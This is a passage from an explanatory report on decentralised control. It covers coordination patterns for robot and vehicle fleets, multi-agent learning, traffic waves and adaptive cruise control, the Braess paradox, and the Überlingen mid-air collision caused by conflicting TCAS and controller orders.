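| Regional planning | Vehicles monitor, analyse and execute; each region has a planner, and the planners coordinate | Two depots agree how many vehicles each will send along A | One region gets no new plans, while the others continue |
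| Hierarchical control | Full loops at several levels, with higher loops adjusting lower ones | A city-wide loop sets a quota for each route, and local loops choose the vehicles | If the top loop fails, lower loops keep their last quotas, which go out of date |

Information sharing can produce the alternation even when every count is correct, because the vehicles share their measurements but not their next actions. Information sharing works better when the robots' adaptations don't compete. In one of Weyns and colleagues' examples, roadside cameras exchange short messages to check that their neighbours are still working. If a camera stops answering, each neighbour removes it from its own list and reorganises locally. Two neighbours can do this at the same time without interfering with each other.

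Coordinated control can prevent conflicts, but reaching agreement takes time and messages. If each of 100 robots sends one message to every other, a single round takes 9,900 messages. Weyns and colleagues describe a system in which all the control loops had to interact before any of them could adapt, which limited the system's size. Robots that only need to agree with a few neighbours avoid most of this messaging and delay.

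Regional planning suits fleets with different owners because each planner can keep its region's data private. However, the vehicles don't coordinate while carrying out a plan, so the planners may have to work out the order and timing of every change in advance.

In a hierarchy, each loop has to work more slowly than the loops below it. If the city-wide loop revises its quotas every minute but the vehicles take ten minutes to respond, it will keep correcting an imbalance that the local loops are already correcting. Weyns and colleagues add that designers may struggle to divide interfering goals between levels, and that a hierarchy with many levels may not meet its overall specification.

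### Dividing a requirement between robots

A team can avoid some conflicts by giving each robot a definite share of the joint requirement. In DECIDE, which Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks introduced in 2015, each component verifies its own contribution to a system-wide requirement. The components exchange summaries of what they can do, then each works out how to divide the requirement and runs its own control loop to deliver its share.

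For example, three robots must take at least 90 sensor readings an hour between them, using as little energy as possible. Robot 1 can guarantee 50 readings an hour, robot 2 can guarantee 40 and robot 3 can guarantee 30. Robot 1 uses the least energy per reading and robot 3 the most. All three calculate the same lowest-energy division from the same summaries, so robots 1 and 2 take the readings and robot 3 stays idle. If robot 1's sensor deteriorates and it can guarantee only 20 readings, it sends a new summary. The robots recalculate, and robot 3 takes the missing 30.

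The robots don't need a leader because they all run the same calculation on the same data. But if robot 3 misses the new summary, it stays idle while the others' plans include 30 readings from it, and the team takes only 60 readings.

*Decentralised Control for Distributed Self-adaptive Systems with Strict Quality-of-Service Requirements* (Yonbawi, 2021) extends this approach to teams whose radio links are too slow for the robots to keep a current model of the whole system. The extended method, nuDECIDE, divides the goals by mathematical optimisation. It then uses probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the probability of an outcome from a model of the robot's possible states. For example, a robot could check its chance of finishing its share of the work before its battery runs out. Yonbawi tested the method on three small robots in a pipeline inspection task and on simulated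 waste collection, with both planned and random events.

### Offers, commitments and safety

Bozhinoski, Garlan and colleagues (2019), in *Managing safety and mission completion via collective run-time adaptation*, treat failures to complete a task differently from threats of collision. In their example, three drones measure carbon dioxide over an area divided into cells 10 metres square. If a tree blocks one drone's path, the drone flies round it and nobody else has to adapt. If a large obstacle keeps it from part of its area, it asks the others for help:

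1. The drone covers what it can and broadcasts a list of the remaining cells.
2. Drones within range offer to cover some of them. They can pass the rest of the request on to drones further away.
3. At a deadline, or earlier if the offers cover everything, the first drone picks the best combination and asks those drones to commit.
4. Each drone checks that its offer still holds, then updates its plan and confirms.

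The final check matters because a drone's battery may have run down since it made its offer. The design allows a mission to be only partly complete, so the drones may finish with some cells uncovered.

Each drone has a safety region that must not overlap another's, so collision avoidance doesn't allow partial solutions. When drones detect a possible collision, they form a temporary group, led by the one with the highest "safety index", a number that ranks how well each can resolve such problems. The leader chooses an avoidance procedure that every member can carry out. Once the group has started its manoeuvre, nothing may interrupt it, and other drones must treat it as a moving obstacle. A drone with both a safety problem and a mission problem deals with safety first.

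Bozhinoski and colleagues used a model checker, a program that works through a system's possible states, to test parts of both procedures for up to 16 robots. They confirmed, for example, that the regions of two groups carrying out manoeuvres never overlap. Their wider proofs assume that the robots share working avoidance procedures. For missions, the proofs also assume that the drone asking for help doesn't fail before the others commit, that connections stay stable, and that no drone commits the same resources to two leaders.

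These mission assumptions are least likely to hold when many drones adapt at once. If two drones lose part of their areas at the same time, both may request the last ten minutes of the same neighbour's battery. A reservation that expires after a few seconds could prevent the neighbour from committing those minutes to both, but it would delay one of the requests. The paper gives no experimental results because the team was still running its simulations.

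### Telling an adaptation from a fault

When one robot starts to behave differently, its teammates may not be able to tell whether it has adapted or broken down. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) reviews methods in which robots detect faults by comparing data with one another. In one, a robot that notices a change checks whether the others have experienced it too, and diagnoses a fault if they haven't. In another, robots compare their neighbours' behaviour and vote on which are faulty.

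Bossens and colleagues note that a robot's unusual behaviour may reflect local conditions such as reduced friction, so a team might vote a robot faulty when it has sensibly slowed down on a slippery patch of floor. Conversely, if a bad software update makes every robot slow down at once, comparing them reveals no difference, and the team may conclude that the floor has changed.

### Why designers decentralise, and what it costs

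The most common reason for using separate loops is that the problem calls for them. Quin and colleagues found this reason in 41 of the 96 studies they reviewed. In city traffic, for example, different owners make decisions in different places. One central planner may never have been a realistic option for the designers in these 41 studies.

Of the 14 studies that reported trade-offs, four listed suboptimal decisions as a drawback and four listed more complex design. Overhead, inconsistency and possible security risks each appeared in two studies. Some studies listed several drawbacks.

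Of the 102 applications in the review, 74 used at least one of Weyns and colleagues' patterns. Hierarchical control was the most common, and 15 applications combined two patterns. Researchers had looked less closely at how the adaptation loops might interfere with each other. Eight studies proposed further work on conflicting decisions, and only two on emergent behaviour. One design that the review cites assumed perfect communication and components that never fail.

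Dragan and colleagues later proposed a way to coordinate loops without a supervisor. Each system assigns a private cost to each of its own strategies, and systems that affect each other also share a cost for each combination. They exchange messages to find the combination with the lowest total:

total cost = cost to system 1 + cost to system 2 + shared cost

In the video example, the video and advertising services both prefer to take more capacity, so that option has a cost of zero for each. Lowering quality has a cost of 10 for the video service and 15 for the advertising service. During high demand, the shared cost is infinite for any combination in which the advertising service takes more capacity. The lowest-cost remaining combination has a total of 15, with the video service taking more capacity and the advertising service lowering its quality. The designer had already decided this outcome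 by ruling out extra capacity for advertising, so the quality of the method's decisions depends on the costs people assign.

The CoADAPT method was tested in a simulated computing service with five applications and up to four workers (machines that process jobs).

| Arrangement | Late jobs | Delayed jobs | Average active workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination, workers kept to a minimum | 3.61% | 1.44% | 1.06 |
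| No coordination, all workers always on | 3.03% | 0.62% | 4.00 |
| CoADAPT | 3.44% | 1.20% | 2.44 |

Coordination used 47% of the extra workers but achieved only 29% of the possible reduction in late jobs. Dragan and colleagues attribute the modest results partly to their cost figures, which they had set by experiment. The method did minimise the total cost it was given, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of applications, because each application shared costs only with the infrastructure. They recommend a different algorithm for tightly coupled systems such as robots, where messages in the one they tested could grow exponentially.

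### Why learning together is hard

A robot that learns by trial and error favours actions that have brought good results. This is harder in a team because each robot's results depend on what the others do, which changes as they learn too. Researchers call this kind of problem non-stationary.

Take two robots that meet repeatedly at a narrow gap. A robot scores 1 if it advances while the other waits, −10 if both advance, and 0 if it waits. If robot B advances with probability q, robot A's average score for advancing is

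(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

Advancing is therefore better than waiting only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose B has been advancing in 5% of encounters. A's average for advancing is 0.45, so A learns to advance. Meanwhile, B has learned from A's earlier caution and now advances half the time, so A's average falls to −4.5. A's earlier experience was accurate, but B has since changed its behaviour.

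One remedy is to learn less from bad results than from good ones. Bossens and colleagues describe a method called hysteretic Q-learning, in which a robot makes smaller updates when its teammates' mistakes probably caused a poor result. Suppose two robots are learning to lift a box together. The first has given lifting a value of 5, but the second lets go and the attempt scores −5. The first robot updates its estimate by

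new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

The value falls to 4 with a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 4.9 if the rate for bad results is 0.01. The lower rate keeps the robot trying while its teammate improves, but the robot will also take much longer to give up if the box is simply too heavy.

### Training together, acting separately

Centralised training with decentralised execution reduces this problem by using information during training that the robots won't have when they act. At the gap, a central learner records both robots' actions, so it can keep separate values for "A advances and B waits" (1) and "both advance" (−10). These values stay correct however often B changes its behaviour. A learner that records only A's action has to average them, and that average shifts when B's behaviour changes. In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the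 other robots do afterwards, so central training doesn't remove the problem completely.

The learner can use these values to train compatible policies, such as A going first and B waiting. Bossens and colleagues describe another approach to training, in which a central controller with complete information solves many simulated cases and robots learn to imitate its choices using only their own sensors and messages. One such system kept working when the robots' vision deteriorated or the size of the team changed. But the method needs a good central solution to imitate, and a new task may require new examples.

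Even after central training, a robot may not be able to observe what it needs to make the right choice, however much information the learner had during training. And if the robots keep learning separately afterwards, each robot's teammates start changing their behaviour again. A fleet operator can avoid this by collecting the robots' experience, retraining them together and updating them all between shifts. The robots then adapt more slowly, but their policies remain compatible.

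### Partners from another fleet

Robots trained together may learn conventions that nobody wrote down. Suppose one supplier's robots have learned that a loaded robot goes first at a door, and another supplier's have learned that the nearer one goes first. Each rule works well within its own fleet.

| Robot from supplier 1 | Robot from supplier 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded, further from the door | Empty, nearer to the door | Both advance |
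| Empty, nearer to the door | Loaded, further from the door | Both wait |

This is the same kind of mismatch that Hammond and colleagues produced with emergency vehicles, though nobody trained these robots to conflict with each other. Central training can prevent it only if the robots train with the other supplier's robots, or with partners that behave like them.

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation without earlier joint training, and Bossens and colleagues list it among the ways to cope with a change of team members. One approach is for a robot to work out its partner's rule from the partner's behaviour and adapt to that rule. This succeeds at the door if only one fleet adapts. If both adapt at once, supplier 1's robots adopt "nearer first" and supplier 2's adopt "loaded first", so they collide or wait in the same situations as before, with the roles reversed. The robots need a reason for only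 some of them to change, as the vehicles on the two routes do, or a rule that both suppliers agree in advance.

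## How do sensible individual choices produce traffic jams?

Two ordinary habits can cause traffic jams even without a collision, a deadlock or a faulty car. Cars that slow down when the car in front does can produce stop-and-go waves on an open road, and cars that each take the quickest route can overload some roads while others have room to spare.

### How a small dip grows

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 15 m/s and the leader briefly slows by 1 m/s. If each follower slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it, the twentieth follower slows by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 m/s. The twenty-ninth would have to slow by more than 15 m/s, so it stops. Every car may have kept a safe gap throughout. Responsibility-sensitive safety, for example, specifies when a car must brake but allows it to brake harder than the car in front.

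A line is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it. To test this, engineers imagine the leader's speed rising and falling regularly at some frequency ω, and measure how far the follower's speed rises and falls in response. The line is string stable if

(size of follower's speed change) / (size of leader's speed change) ≤ 1 for every ω

The condition has to hold at every frequency because a car may smooth out a quick tap on the brakes but amplify a slow change lasting half a minute.

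A drop in speed grows as it passes back through a line of cars because each car reacts late and then has to slow down further to recover its gap. Suppose a car tries to stay exactly 30 metres behind its leader. The leader slows from 20 to 19 m/s and the follower matches it one second later, so the gap shrinks by a metre. To get that metre back, the follower has to drive slower than 19 m/s for a while. The car behind it then has to slow down even more.

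A car that aims to stay 1.5 seconds behind does better. Its target gap falls from 30 to 28.5 metres as it slows to 19 m/s, so it need not regain the lost metre and can slow down gently over another half metre. A car with a half-second target would still have to regain half a metre. Long time gaps and quick reactions keep a line of cars steady, but long gaps mean fewer cars fit on the road.

### A jam with no cause

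Human drivers amplify dips too. Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 by asking the drivers of 22 cars to keep to a steady 30 km/h on a circular track 230 metres round. According to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the study, traffic flowed freely at first. Small variations in speed then built up from car to car until some cars briefly stopped, even though the track had no junctions, lane changes or roadworks.

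The cars were close together. Each had about 10.5 metres of track, including its own length, so if the cars were 4 metres long, the gaps were about 0.8 seconds at the intended speed. According to Sugiyama, free flow becomes unstable above a critical density, so the same small variations would have died out with fewer cars.

On a ring, a disturbance that leaves the last car reaches the first one again, so 22 cars can imitate an endless line. But the curve keeps speeds low. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) calculate that with a radius of about 40 metres, cars must stay below 12 m/s for the drivers to be comfortable. They propose a "virtual ring" on a straight road, in which the leading car receives radio messages from the last car and responds as if it were following it. Drivers could then repeat the experiment at motorway speeds.

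### Does cruise control damp the waves?

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car in front and adjusts the speed automatically, so it might be expected to do better than a person. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. Each car followed a leader through a series of speed changes. The researchers couldn't read the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

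acceleration = k₁(s − s₀ − hv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap, s₀ the gap at standstill, h the time gap, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car in front. k₁ is how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ is how strongly it matches the speed of the car in front. The researchers also allowed for a sensor delay of up to a second.

All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings. The fitted numbers show by how much. With no sensor delay, a car obeying this rule would be string stable if

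k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

For the 14 combinations of car and setting, the left-hand side is between about 0.3 and 0.9, and the delay makes stability even harder to achieve. A car with k₁ = 0.05 would need a k₂ of at least 0.45 with a two-second gap and almost 1 with a one-second gap, but the highest k₂ in the tests was 0.34. Stronger responses make the ride less comfortable, which may be why manufacturers avoid them. In *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that commercial systems focus on safety and comfort rather than traffic flow.

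Gunter and colleagues then checked their finding on a line of real cars. A robot-driven leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, followed by seven identical cars with their cruise control on its shortest setting. Each car braked harder than the one before. The last dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and its driver had to take over. The dip had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. The fitted model predicted a final dip of only 21 mph, so it may underestimate the problem.

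In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 electric car and found that it was also string unstable, but that moderately long lines of them could still damp some disturbances. Car models also differed widely. In simulations of the 2018 cars, one model at its shortest setting lost its cruise control in any line of more than four vehicles, while another kept it in lines of up to 15.

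These cars are eight or more years old, and manufacturers may have changed their software since. The tests also didn't compare cruise control with human drivers, who might have amplified the dip even faster. So replacing people with such systems could still reduce jams, although it would not prevent them.

### One car that steadies twenty

A single car can damp a wave by driving at a steadier speed than the traffic ahead. It lets a gap open when that traffic speeds up, then uses up the gap instead of braking when the traffic slows, so the cars behind it also travel at a steadier speed.

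In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried this on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. They told the human drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth out the waves. After a wave had formed, one car switched to a way of driving meant to damp waves. The table compares the first period that had a wave with the best period under control.

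| How the one car chose its speed | Variation in speed | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a target from an outside observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, with a target from an outside observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Automatic, with a target from its own average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

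In the first experiment, a target speed of 6.5 m/s weakened the wave and 7.5 m/s almost removed it. At 8 m/s, the target was faster than the traffic as a whole, so the car kept catching up and braking, and a wave returned.

In the first two experiments, somebody who could see the whole ring set the car's target speed. In the third, the car set its own target by averaging its speed over 38 seconds, about the time of one lap. On-board information was therefore enough to damp the wave, though this was also the only experiment in which throughput fell. The comparison isn't exact, because the third experiment used one more car and a different controller.

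The figures for fuel and braking are more convincing than the one for throughput. In the first experiment, throughput was highest, at 2,133 cars an hour, after the researchers had switched the controller off, compared with 2,085 in the best period under control. Comparing each wave with the best controlled period also favours the method, because an operator would not know the best target in advance. On a motorway, drivers in other lanes could move into the gap that the controlled car needs.

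### What radio messages change

With sensors alone, cars in a line respond to braking one after another. If each driver or controller reacts a second after the car ahead, the twentieth follower starts to slow 20 seconds after the leader. A radio message can reach all twenty followers in about a tenth of a second, so they can slow together. When the leader slows by 1 m/s, a car that responds a tenth of a second later loses only 10 centimetres of its gap and has almost no distance to recover.

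Communication between cars makes short gaps possible. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, even with human-driven cars in the line, but no car on sale at the time offered it. Lee and colleagues describe a much earlier demonstration, held in 1997 on Interstate 15 in San Diego, in which cars exchanged messages and drove close together at high speed. Its developers struggled with unreliable communications, inaccurate positioning and the cost of extending the infrastructure, and the programme ended when research budgets shrank.

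This is still decentralised control, but the short gaps are safe only while the messages arrive. Suppose twenty cars follow one another at 25 m/s with half-second gaps. If the radio link fails and they need 1.5 seconds instead, each has to add 25 metres to its gap, and the line grows by half a kilometre. The cars at the back have to slow considerably to make that room, so losing the link can start a wave.

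### The trial on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, tested wave damping in rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. It put 100 cars, mostly Nissan Rogues, on Interstate 24 and hired drivers to steer them. The consortium aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data from Chassis* (2025).

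The control system combined central and local control. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimated the state of the traffic and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A computer in each car used both the target and its own measurements, and in the Nissans it changed the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control. The cars did not send each other messages.

According to Lee and colleagues, the work needed both levels. The central planner could warn a car about traffic far beyond the range of its sensors, but its main outside data source averaged speeds over all lanes in sections of about half a mile, and the figures were roughly three minutes old. At a typical speed of 5 m/s, a wave moving backwards would travel 900 metres in that time, more than the length of a section. The planner could therefore detect slow traffic ahead of a car but not locate the next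 wave exactly. It improved its estimate using reports the fleet sent every second. Each car dealt with the vehicle directly in front of it.

The on-board computer also had to decide how closely to follow the planner's advice. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California* concludes that a good controller balances following that advice with not falling too far behind the traffic.

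The team chose its controllers by simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that learned by trial and error using recorded journeys on the same road. One trained for low speeds improved fuel economy by up to 23% when the simulated traffic contained waves, and raised throughput by up to 15% at a bottleneck. But it slowed traffic by 28% when the road was clear, so the team used it only below 60 mph and another controller above that. In a simulation of real congestion, the two controllers together improved fuel economy by 9.1% with 4% of cars under their control. These simulations all used a single lane, so other cars could not cut in.

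During the week on the road, more than 80 Nissans drove with their ordinary cruise control on Monday, and bad weather kept most of the fleet off the road on Tuesday. The full fleet used the learned controller on the other three days. The Speed Planner's server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday. On Thursday, it responded slowly or not at all because one database query had become too demanding. The team fixed this by running the query at intervals and storing the results, and 100 cars drove on Friday.

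The researchers measured the effect with 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. One car could account for several paths, because the software sometimes lost track of it and started a new one. Jang and colleagues report that the controlled cars appeared to reduce the waves on several consistent measures, but they call this finding preliminary and say further analysis could overturn it. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report from the same trial that a single car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced the variation in speed.

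*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. If that is right, the savings near those cars exceeded the consortium's target, but the whole motorway may not have saved as much. Cameras can't measure fuel use, so researchers have to calculate it from each vehicle's speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. Traffic also varies from one morning to the next, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without the controlled cars.

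The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence that a few cars can steady a busy motorway, and weaker evidence about how much fuel they save. It can't show how much the central planner contributed, because no matching fleet ran without one and the server failed on two of the three mornings when the full fleet relied on it.

### A new road that makes every trip longer

Even steady traffic can be slow if too many drivers choose the same roads. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example in 1968. In a common textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B.

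| Road | Minutes with n cars on it |
|---|---|
| Start to A | n / 100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | n / 100 |

The drivers settle into two equal groups. With 2,000 cars on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

Now the government opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver who goes from Start to A, across the link and on to End needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. As they do, the two narrow roads fill up. With all 4,000 cars on both of them, the trip takes

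4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

No driver has a reason to return to either of the old routes, because that trip would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The new road has made every trip 15 minutes longer, even though each driver has chosen the quickest route available.

These drivers have perfect information, unlike the vehicles that kept alternating between two routes, and their traffic is stable. Traffic engineers call this stable pattern a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes while the others keep theirs.

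### The price of anarchy

To measure how much drivers lose by choosing for themselves, researchers compare their total travel time with the lowest total that any assignment of drivers to routes could achieve:

price of anarchy = total time in the worst equilibrium / lowest possible total time

A value of 1 means that selfish choices add no delay overall. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the value is at most 4/3 in a road network of any shape if the delay on every road is linear, meaning that it has the form a + bn with neither a nor b negative.

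Two roads are enough to reach the limit. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone uses it and takes 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, half would take 60 minutes and half would take 30, for an average of 45. Individual choice therefore makes the average trip 60/45 = 4/3 times as long as it would be with an even split.

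Linear delay is a strong assumption, because real roads tend to stay fast until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. A standard American formula makes the added delay grow with the fourth power of traffic. If the second road in the example took 60x⁴ minutes, all drivers would still use it and take 60 minutes, but the best division would put about two thirds of them on it and cut the average to 28 minutes. The price of anarchy would be about 2.15, which Roughgarden later proved is the worst possible value for delays that grow no faster than the fourth power.

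### Adding automated cars

Automated cars that exchange messages can follow one another closely, so a road can carry more of them. Even so, replacing human-driven cars with automated ones doesn't always reduce delay. Mehr and Horowitz (2019) proved this in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?* for networks in which the number of trips is fixed, every car takes its own quickest route, and delays follow the standard American formula.

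If everyone travels between the same two places and closer following raises every road's capacity in the same proportion, more automated cars never increase the total delay. If some roads gain more capacity than others, the total delay can go up.

Suppose the link from A to B in Braess's network is a narrow road that takes z/10 minutes when z human-driven cars use it. About 240 drivers take it, and all trips last 66.2 minutes. Automated cars then replace all the human-driven ones. They can follow each other closely on the link, which doubles its capacity and cuts the time to z/20 minutes, but junctions prevent them from doing this on the other roads. About 450 cars now use the link, and all trips last 67.3 minutes. Trips take longer because the improved link draws more traffic onto the two roads that were already congested.

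Mehr and Horowitz also found that a mixed network can have more than one equilibrium, with different total delays. The same cars may take longer overall if the automated ones end up on roads where close following helps little. The share of automated cars is therefore not enough to predict a city's traffic. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show that extra delay is possible but not how often it would occur in a real city.

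### Would a central router solve the problem?

A central router could choose everyone's route and minimise the total time. In Braess's network with the free link, it would send 500 drivers across the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes.

| Arrangement | Drivers on the link | Their trip | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver chooses | 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |
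| Link closed | 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| Central router | 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |

The router saves over 15 minutes per trip compared with free choice. Closing the link without using a router saves 15 minutes, so most of the router's benefit comes from keeping drivers off that link.

Roughgarden and Tardos's bound also limits how much any router can reduce total travel time. With linear delays, the reduction is at most a quarter, and it will be much smaller on networks where drivers already spread themselves well. With fourth-power delays, the limit rises to a little over half. These limits assume that the router has accurate information. A router that works from old traffic counts can itself cause traffic to alternate between routes.

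The router's plan also depends on some drivers accepting slower routes. In the table, 3,500 drivers take 67.5 minutes while others take 45, and any one of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by ignoring the instructions and crossing the link. A taxi company can order its cars to comply. For private drivers, a city could charge a toll on the link worth 22.5 minutes of their time, which would make all the routes equally attractive. It could also let each driver use the link on one trip in eight, so that everybody averaged 64.7 minutes.

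A router that controls only some of the cars faces a harder problem. Suppose it directs 1,000 automated cars and sends half of them along each of the old routes, while 3,000 human drivers choose for themselves. The human drivers all use the link, and this routing cuts their trips from 80 minutes to 70. The passengers in the automated cars still take 80 minutes, and each of them could save ten minutes by switching to a car that the router doesn't control.

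## What happens when a central controller and an on-board system give different orders?

Airliners have both central and decentralised protection against collisions. A controller on the ground keeps them apart, at cruising height usually by 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. If that fails, an on-board computer instructs the crew to climb or descend. Either system can prevent a collision, but having both can cause one if one crew obeys the controller and the other obeys its computer, as happened near Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002.

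### How two aircraft agree who climbs

The on-board computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision, explains how it works. The unit sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, the unit recalculates how long it will be until the aircraft are closest. On a collision course, this is roughly

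time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, the crew receives a traffic advisory, a warning to look for the other aircraft, when 48 seconds remain. If the aircraft are still going to pass too close vertically when 35 seconds remain, the crew receives a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend". The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second. The traffic advisory came when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, 50 seconds before the collision, and the resolution advisory came at 7.11 nautical miles, 36 seconds before it.

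If both units chose a direction independently, they might both choose "climb". The first to choose therefore transmits its choice, and the other has to take the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address changes its choice. The units also avoid making the aircraft cross each other's height, so the lower aircraft normally descends.

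The crews still have to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS II assumes they will start within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

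| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew first calls Zurich, 64 nautical miles from the Boeing |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
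| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev had come down by about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The other figures in the next table assume that a crew following TCAS responds after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute.

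| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered | About 750 feet apart | About 1,500 feet apart |

As with the two robots in the aisle, only one of the four joint actions ends in a collision. If both crews had followed the controller, who had given the Boeing no new order, the outcome would have been the one in the top left cell. If both had followed TCAS, it would have been the one in the bottom right.

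The BFU concludes that the Tupolev's crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first. The copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, twice pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. But the instructor in command trusted the controller, whose second call seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

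The controller did not know about the TCAS orders because the equipment did not yet send them to the ground automatically. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report the manoeuvre. One pilot was away from his seat when the order came, and the radio channel was then busy with the controller's call to the Tupolev.

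TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders, telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. The version on board allowed a reversal only if the aircraft had already changed places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. They descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met that condition.

### Failures on the ground and in the rules

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest. The Swiss air navigation company had tolerated this practice at night for years. He was using two workstations and two radio frequencies, one of them for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode for maintenance, so it no longer displayed the visual conflict warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

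The main telephone system was also off for maintenance, and a fault in the backup kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had received their own conflict warning, tried 11 times to phone him. They did not call the aircraft directly because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. Most of the central system's backups failed or were out of use that night, partly because of the same maintenance work.

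The written rules were unclear about whether the crew should obey the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. The BFU lists these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the late order from Zurich and the crew's descent against the TCAS order.

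In a near miss 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The pilots saw each other's aircraft in time, and the two planes, carrying 677 people, missed each other by little more than 100 metres. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747.

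### Deciding in advance who prevails

A rule that crews must always obey the controller would also have prevented the collision at Überlingen, if both crews had followed it. There are good reasons to give TCAS precedence instead, since it recalculates every second, gives both aircraft compatible orders and intervenes only when the controller has probably failed to keep them apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization made this precedence explicit in November 2003. Current guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to tell the controller immediately. After receiving this report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

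The order of precedence has to include every system that can give an urgent command. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority over the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. A similar question of precedence arises when a person remotely assists a robotaxi.

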